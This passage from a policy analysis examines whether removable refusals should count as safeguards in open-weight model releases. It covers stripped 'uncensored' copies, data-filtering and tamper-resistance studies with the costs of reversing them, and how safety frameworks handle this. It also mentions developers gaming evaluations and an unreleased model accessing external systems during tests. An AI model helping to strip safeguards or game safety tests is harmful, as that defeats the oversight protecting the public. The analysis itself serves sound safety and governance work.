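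The same toolmaker said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The earlier calculation of partial credit assumed that refusals would keep their full effect for a month, which may be too long for a popular model. But casual misusers will not all hear about a stripped copy on the day it appears, so refusals probably lose their deterrent effect more slowly than stripped copies spread.

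Users still have to find a suitable copy and run it. Running a large model used to require expensive hardware, but companies have begun to run them for users. SC Media, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a service that lets customers use modified versions of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 through a web browser. The company presents the service as a tool for security testing and says it is working on preventing violence, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

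Hosting sites can make copies harder to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face took down one model that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, but that many other stripped models remained on the site in November 2026. A wider purge would probably stop some casual misusers, but the toolmaker is preparing to keep his software available if large platforms remove stripped models.

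### How many stripped copies there are

Several counts from 2026 give a sense of the supply, although they measure different things.

| Count | Who supplied it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12,360 repositories | 10a Labs, from its own search of Hugging Face | Pages linked to safeguard removal, including 3,471 original uncensored models |
| Over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024 | Hugging Face's listings, as NPR reported them | Models whose refusals people removed by one particular method |
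| More than 6,500 models in July | Stokel-Walker | Models on Hugging Face with labels indicating that they lack safeguards |
| More than 3,500 models and 13 million downloads | The maker of one removal tool, speaking to the Financial Times | Models that people created with that tool |

These counts overlap, so they cannot be added together. The 10a Labs figure is the largest partly because it counts repositories rather than distinct models. Many repositories hold compressed or combined versions of models whose refusals someone else had already removed. These versions make a model harder to withdraw, because they remain when the original is deleted.

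The tenfold increase that NPR reported may overstate the overall growth in models stripped of their refusals, because it covers only one method of removal. Some of the increase could come from people switching to that method, which now accounts for more models on Hugging Face than the others do, according to a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

The download figure is harder to interpret. The total for leading open models in *The ATOM Report*, given earlier, is roughly 230 times as large, but the two totals cover different periods and models, so the comparison is only rough. The toolmaker also has a reason to want his software to look popular.

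Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Repeat downloads inflate the counts, but one download can serve thousands of people if a company uses it to run a chatbot, and the counts exclude copies that people share privately. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's full download history, used internal data with duplicates removed because the public figures are less precise.

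Downloads also don't show what people do with the models. Schwartz mentioned legitimate uses such as cybersecurity research, and a researcher at the Nebraska centre said that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. NPR also reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. The counts show that stripped models are plentiful, but an assessor can't learn from them how many users had first been refused by another model, or how many would have given up if no stripped copy had existed.

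### Whether removal damages the model

Removing refusals changes the same weights that store a model's knowledge, so it could make the model worse at other things. If it did, even people determined to misuse the model would get a weaker one than the developer built, and refusals would deserve some credit for reducing the risk from them too.

The evidence suggests that models usually lose little ability when their refusals are removed. In the safety-gap measurements described earlier, Llama models kept their knowledge after researchers removed the refusals, and OpenAI's refusal-free version of gpt-oss kept its general scientific ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves. But exam questions might not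 reveal damage that shows up in long projects, and nobody appears to have measured that kind of loss across leading open models.

A developer that thinks removing refusals seriously damages its model can test for this. Suppose a version of the model that never went through refusal training scores 60 for catastrophic risk, and the best copy the developer can make with refusals removed scores 54. The developer could then argue for recording 54. It would have to use the least damaging removal method available, or it would underestimate the risk, because people will choose whichever published copy works best and somebody may repair the damage with more training.

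### Making modification costly

Developers can try to make safeguards last by training a model to resist later modification. For example, they can expose the model to simulated tampering during training or disrupt how it processes dangerous topics internally. Casper and colleagues report that several proposed defences, including some designed specifically to resist tampering, failed when other researchers tested them. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less fluent or less knowledgeable in general, so developers competing on quality will be reluctant to use them.

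These defences have to block access to knowledge that the model still has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge, so that removing the refusals exposes less of it.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested this second approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). They trained one model on the full collection and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main collection. A milder version used a small AI model to review some of these documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

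The researchers tested the models with biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that did not show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, while their general knowledge did not decline.

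The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by the best methods applied after pretraining. Ordinary training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the other methods.

The filtered models still performed well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. An additional safeguard blocked this at first, but no model withstood supplied text combined with further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. That is more reassuring for a single fact than for a project that requires someone to understand and combine dozens of papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of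 whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field can use a search tool as well as one that has it.

Filtering also seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive from text almost anywhere in its training data. A developer that filters out dangerous virology would therefore still need refusals for harassment and fraud.

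These experiments provide only limited evidence about leading models, because the models tested were small, had no training as chat assistants, and were evaluated only on proxy tests. OpenAI's reduction of biology data for gpt-oss, described earlier, made no measurable difference, so whether filtering works may depend heavily on how thoroughly a developer does it.

### Later tests of filtering

Work published in 2026 supports filtering training data to limit what a model learns, but its evidence on how long the effect lasts is more mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the medical-text performance of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about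 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

Filtering set back the original training by a factor of 7,000, but an attacker would not need 7,000 times as much computing to reverse it. Against deliberate retraining, the filtered models were about ten times as robust as models treated with a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford also taught the filtered models to refuse medical questions, more successfully than they taught an unfiltered model. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge might be too naive to notice malicious requests. The refusal result partly answers that worry, but recognising a medical question is easier than recognising a disguised harmful purpose.

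Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found filtering much easier to reverse in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised models that learn from protein sequences and have up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins but about as good at other tasks. Training them on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance, and the computing cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case. One of the larger models lost some performance on other proteins in the process, but less than a tenth of what it regained on viral ones.

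Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with the skill and a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that 300 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms, but they expected the data to be a more serious obstacle. The data they used came from a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to produce. Genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

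*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether missing knowledge explains the results of *Deep Ignorance* at all. The same model can be written in mathematically equivalent forms that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. When Rosati and colleagues accounted for this, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or reverse. They conclude that filtering can still be useful, but that removing information does not by itself guarantee resistance to tampering.

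Their evidence is narrower than some of their wording suggests. They ran 293 rounds of training, compared with 10,000 in the original study, so they did not directly retest its longest runs. When they changed only the filtered model's form, it caught up with the unfiltered model on the questions it trained on but still scored 54 per cent on new questions, against the unfiltered model's 60. The results varied enough between runs that this difference may not mean much. When they also put the unfiltered model into a form that learns more slowly, the filtered model scored higher on new questions, at 54 per cent to 43. Still, a developer can no longer treat slow relearning as proof that filtering caused the resistance.

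Combining the two approaches may work better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and also used some of them, at intervals throughout pretraining, to push the model away from learning medicine. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to match the unfiltered model on medical text, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may continue to grow with size. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the number used in pretraining.

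In that experiment, filtering alone resisted only about 100,000 tokens of training, some 3,000 times less than *Deep Ignorance* reported for its models. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and filters. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well their models answered questions. A token count is therefore of little use as a measure of resistance unless the developer also states which ability the attacker was trying to recover.

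### What resistance would have to show

Before a developer claims credit for a lasting safeguard, it should show that defeating the safeguard would cost more than the adversary in its threat scenario can spend, counting computing, data and expertise. If the twentyfold gain in *DETER* carried over to the model in *Deep Ignorance*, where one training run costs about $50, the computing would cost about $1,000. That is negligible for the adversary OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss, who could spend perhaps a million dollars or more. The safeguard might earn credit if the data cost far more than the computing, but the developer would need evidence of that cost.

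The evidence should come from the model the developer plans to release, because results from a model with a billion parameters may not apply to one several hundred times larger. People who did not design the safeguard should try to defeat it by several methods, with enough time to adapt when one fails, and the developer should report the successful attack that required the fewest resources. The testers should also give the model relevant documents and a search tool. Casper and colleagues say that no standard procedure for such tests exists yet, and they know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported retraining it adversarially before release.

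A safeguard that passes testing will still weaken as computing gets cheaper and attackers learn more. The developer can't strengthen copies that people have already downloaded, so the credit it gets for the safeguard should depend on how long the safeguard is likely to hold, with a margin for attacks nobody has tried. The developer should also consider whether an adversary could use an equally capable model without the safeguard.

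Filtering has a better chance of meeting this standard than refusal training because it keeps knowledge about weapons out of the model. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in and suppresses its use, so a person can remove the refusals without knowing anything about weapons. Restoring filtered knowledge requires the right material and perhaps an expert to select it. Far fewer people could publish a model with this knowledge restored than one with its refusals removed, and many of those who could would have less need of the model's help. But a single expert who published a restored model would give novices the missing knowledge too.

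Refusals and filtering also affect different parts of a risk assessment. In the formula for residual risk, refusals work through *r*, the refusal rate, and *s*, the share of the risk that comes from people who will accept a refusal. Successful filtering lowers *P*, the risk before mitigation, because the model is less capable even when it answers every question. A developer can check whether filtering has had this effect by testing a version of the model without refusals.

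## How other frameworks and rules treat refusals in open-weight models

OpenAI, Google, and the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI all rate a model's dangerous capabilities by what it could do without its refusals. Their frameworks are less clear about what should happen when a developer argues that refusals make it safe to publish the weights of a model rated as highly capable in these areas.

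### Which version of the model developers test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tries to measure everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of a new model, so its testers use a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". They also adapt the tests to the access outsiders will have, and OpenAI gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Refusals cannot lower a rating based on these tests. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

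OpenAI also rejects an older way of checking safeguards, "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". A low score on such a rerun may only reflect refusals that are easy to get around. OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately, choosing how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach.

The critical capability levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise describe risk before mitigation. Google sets them by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. Refusals therefore should not affect whether a model reaches a level, if Google tests a version that doesn't refuse.

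Google can clearly foresee people removing refusals from Gemma, its family of open-weight models, and has acknowledged this. Google DeepMind advertises that the smallest Gemma 4 models can run completely offline on phones, where the company cannot monitor their use. Google may not need to count refusals as a mitigation for these models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, classed Gemma models up to version 3 as below the frontier, so low capability alone might justify publishing them. If a later Gemma model reached a critical level, Google would have to decide whether refusals count as a mitigation on a device it does not control.

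In the framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues ask developers to assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights through fine-tuning. They describe four kinds of outsider: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors whose resources rival the developer's. Publishing the weights gives all four access, and the developer can't exclude some of them as a hosting company can.

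Support for this kind of testing extends beyond developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists pre-release "testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm" among its priorities for open-weight models. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The document is a research agenda, so no developer has to follow it.

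### Whether refusals can justify a release

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. OpenAI can make three kinds of claim about misuse, and at least one of them has to deal with every plausible known route to severe harm:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for example because it refuses and is "robust to jailbreaks that would circumvent those refusals".
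- **Usage monitoring:** the company would stop or catch misusers before they did an unacceptable amount of harm.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get the model will not use it in a dangerous way.

OpenAI therefore counts refusals as a mitigation. But once it publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or choose users, so its case has to rest entirely on robustness. Its examples of evidence for robustness are mostly about jailbreaks, but the claim is that users cannot elicit the capability, which also covers retraining, a well-known way to elicit it. Ordinary refusals would fail on that reading. Filtering the training data, which OpenAI lists under the same claim, might do better.

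OpenAI's framework does not explicitly rule out credit for refusals in published weights, so someone at OpenAI could still argue for it. The strongest obstacle to that argument would be the requirement to address every plausible known route. OpenAI also suggests measuring how often its testers succeed with a given amount of resources. If it applied that measure to retraining, it would have to report how little money and effort it takes to remove ordinary refusals.

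A clause on marginal risk also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another company releases a model at the High level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. If the other company had published weights with ordinary refusal training, OpenAI could not easily meet the last condition by publishing a model with slightly better refusals, because people could remove the refusals from both models.

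These rules may soon change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, so developers of many smaller open-weight models can ignore it. Companies that sign the chapter commit to a framework for ensuring that the systemic risks from their models (broadly, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models) "are acceptable", according to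 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a web edition of the Code. Since the chapter also covers mitigations, a company can in principle use refusals to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Two of the chapter's general principles make that argument harder for open weights. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. OpenAI has tested an open-weight model before release by retraining it for harm, and Meta has committed to similar tests. A signatory that tested only the version it planned to release would therefore struggle to call its method state of the art. It could still rely on simpler tests if the model was plainly too weak to be dangerous.

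Signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. The developer of an open-weight model can do this by attacking its own copy with new methods and tracking published copies from which other people have removed the refusals, though it cannot repair copies already in circulation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and says it therefore encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

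OpenAI describes how it applies the Code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly as its public summary for the EU. It says it chooses mitigations "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". It also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For published weights, one such condition is that somebody removes the refusals and shares the modified model. The developer should expect this within days or hours of release, so a justification that depends on intact refusals would become invalid almost immediately.

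Tse and colleagues come closest to a direct answer. They sort models into three zones by risk. A model in the green zone can have a full open-weight release, but only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable "for both the base model and potential post-release modifications", which they say include uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. A developer therefore cannot use removable refusals to move a model into the green zone.

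In the yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, the developer can choose a restricted or staged release. It might give the weights to vetted researchers, or host the model while it decides whether to publish the weights. Refusals can help there because the developer still controls access. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

The yellow zone has a loophole. A staged release can end with the developer publishing the weights to everyone, which removes the access controls that made the risk tolerable. If the developer has not moved the model into the green zone by then, it has published the model without the restrictions it needed. Tse and colleagues could close this gap by requiring developers to classify the model again before the last stage. They already recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the method of release changes.

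### Wider margins and restricted access

Tse and colleagues want a wider safety margin for open weights, applied to the model's capability as released, but they do not put a number on the margin. Developers would instead make an overall judgement based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

A margin of this kind cannot replace testing a model that has been retrained to remove its refusals. In an invented example, a hosted model must score below 20 for catastrophic risk, and a developer sets the limit for open weights at 8. Two models both score 6 as released, so both pass. After somebody removes their refusals, the smaller one scores 16, which is still below 20, but the larger one scores 45. FAR.AI's measurements of Llama models suggest that a margin would often be too narrow for larger models, since the gap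 between the two versions grew with model size. A margin is more useful when added to a test on retrained models, to allow for attacks that the developer did not try.

Including society's resilience in the judgement has some merit, because a model that could help someone order dangerous DNA is less of a threat where suppliers screen every order. But published weights can be downloaded in any country, including those with no screening, so a developer should not base its decision on the best-protected countries.

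Tse and colleagues also propose lighter testing for models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. This saves effort on releases that add little risk, but a model's distance from the frontier doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. In July 2025, OpenAI was treating a hosted system as High in biology. An open model that trails today's best by a year could therefore be about as capable as a system that OpenAI thought needed special safeguards.

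Özcan and colleagues suggest several levels of access instead of a choice between open and closed. They argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks "can be effectively mitigated". Most models could remain freely available. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would give the weights only to researchers whose identity and credentials it had checked, much as biomedical databases such as UK Biobank control access to sensitive data. Other users could work with the model in an environment that doesn't expose the weights.

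This proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, and refusals that cost a few dollars to remove are poor evidence that a risk is under control. But Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to safety institutes and other experts, so a developer could not decide about a particular model using the proposal alone. Under restricted access, a leak by any one recipient has the same result as an open release. If each of 500 approved researchers had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent. A developer that relied on such a scheme would need strict security at each institution and a fairly short list of recipients.

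The Future of Life Institute compares companies on whether their safeguards resist tampering. Its table covers eight companies and lists "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven that had published the weights of at least one model. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published leading models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had kept their best models closed and published weaker ones. Companies therefore get no credit in this comparison for refusals that retraining can remove.

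The entry would be more informative if the institute published the cost of the cheapest attack known to defeat each model's safeguards, with the date of the test. As it stands, a company whose safeguard survived $50 of retraining might claim to be ahead of the others, even though it would stop almost nobody.

### Three possible rules

A framework could state its position on refusals in published weights by adopting one of three rules. A shipped-model rule would count refusals if the model passes its tests in the form the developer releases. A survival rule would count only the protection that remains after a stated amount of hostile training. A separate-record rule would not count refusals towards catastrophic thresholds, but would record how well they work against everyday misuse.

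The table applies these rules to one hypothetical model. The model is high risk before mitigation. As shipped, it is moderate risk because it refuses nearly all dangerous requests, but a small amount of hostile training makes it high risk again. The framework permits open release only at moderate risk or below.

| Rule | Can the developer publish the weights? | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
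| Shipped-model | Yes | Tests of the released version, including hostile prompts |
| Survival | No | Tests after skilled attackers have retrained the model, with their budget, data and time stated |
| Separate-record | No | Capability tests on a refusal-free version, plus refusal rates for fraud, harassment and similar harms |

The existing frameworks mix these approaches. Meta's example acceptance test is a shipped-model rule if its hostile tests include only prompts. OpenAI's robustness claim becomes a survival rule if the company applies it to retraining. The green zone in Tse and colleagues' framework is also close to a survival rule, because it requires modified versions to be acceptable too.

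None of these frameworks states the separate-record rule in full, but OpenAI already separates the two kinds of harm to some extent. It reserves the *Preparedness Framework* for severe harm and handles political persuasion through its product policies and investigations of misuse. It kept this separation when it tested gpt-oss.

The survival and separate-record rules lead to the same result here because the invented model's refusals do not last. The results would differ if a developer could make refusals last. Suppose removing them cost $10 million and the adversary in the threat scenario could spend at most $1 million. Under the survival rule, the developer could count the refusals and publish the weights. Under the separate-record rule, the developer would still rate the model as high risk and withhold the weights. Successful data filtering can lower the rating under either rule.

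### How developers could game the rules, and how the rules could misjudge a model

The shipped-model rule is the easiest to apply and the easiest to game. A developer can train the model on prompts similar to those in the test, or leave out of the test the kinds of attack the model handles badly. Even an honest developer would learn nothing about how the model behaves after somebody retrains it. The rule can also fail a harmless model if the test counts refusals without checking whether the answers are useful. A small model that knows almost nothing about pathogens but tries to answer every question could fall short of an 80 per cent minimum for refusals, while a much more knowledgeable model that refuses would pass.

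The amount of hostile training is the easiest number to manipulate under the survival rule. A developer that knows its safeguard fails after $500 of computing can set the test budget at $400. It can also choose inexperienced attackers or stop them after one method fails. Tse and colleagues warn that existing durability tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are. A framework could reduce these problems by requiring the developer to fix the budget before testing, base it on the threat scenario, and let outsiders carry out the attack.

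The budget also goes out of date. Suppose a safeguard costs $12,000 to defeat at release and the adversary in the scenario can spend $5,000, so the safeguard passes. If the cost of the attack halves every year, it will fall to $3,000 after two years, and the adversary will be able to afford it. A developer that expects people to use the model for three years would have to require a cost of more than $40,000 at release, before allowing for better methods or for somebody richer who removes the safeguard and shares the result.

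A harmless model can fail the survival rule because the hostile training may itself supply the missing knowledge. Suppose the limit for catastrophic risk is 20, and a new model scores 10 with its refusals removed and 30 after training on a large collection of specialist biology. The new model fails, but a two-year-old model that anyone can download goes from 9 to 29 after the same training. Most of the danger came from the specialist collection, so withholding the new model would prevent very little. The developer can detect this by giving the older model the same training and reporting the difference between the two as marginal risk. OpenAI did not do this for the rival models when it tested gpt-oss.

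The separate-record rule removes the incentive to exaggerate how well refusals work, but it gives the developer a reason to make a poor refusal-free version for testing. If that version still refuses a third of the questions, or has lost some of its ability, the model will look less capable than it is. This can happen unintentionally, as with Meta's "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark. A developer should report how often the test version refused, and repeat the refused questions by another method before recording a score.

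The threshold a framework sets between catastrophe and everyday misuse also matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework* include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 100 people would be catastrophic only by the second definition. A developer using the higher threshold could count refusals to help with such an attack as a success against lesser harms, without ever assessing what a copy of the model would do with its refusals removed. The lower threshold includes attacks that one impulsive person might attempt, for which refusals could make more difference.

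The separate-record rule will sometimes block a release that would have done no harm. A model might do well on written biology tests but give little help in a laboratory, or be so large that nobody who wanted to misuse it could run it. Refusals would not change the rating in either case. The developer would need other evidence, such as a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the refusal-free model. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a small developer that could not afford one might withhold a safe model.
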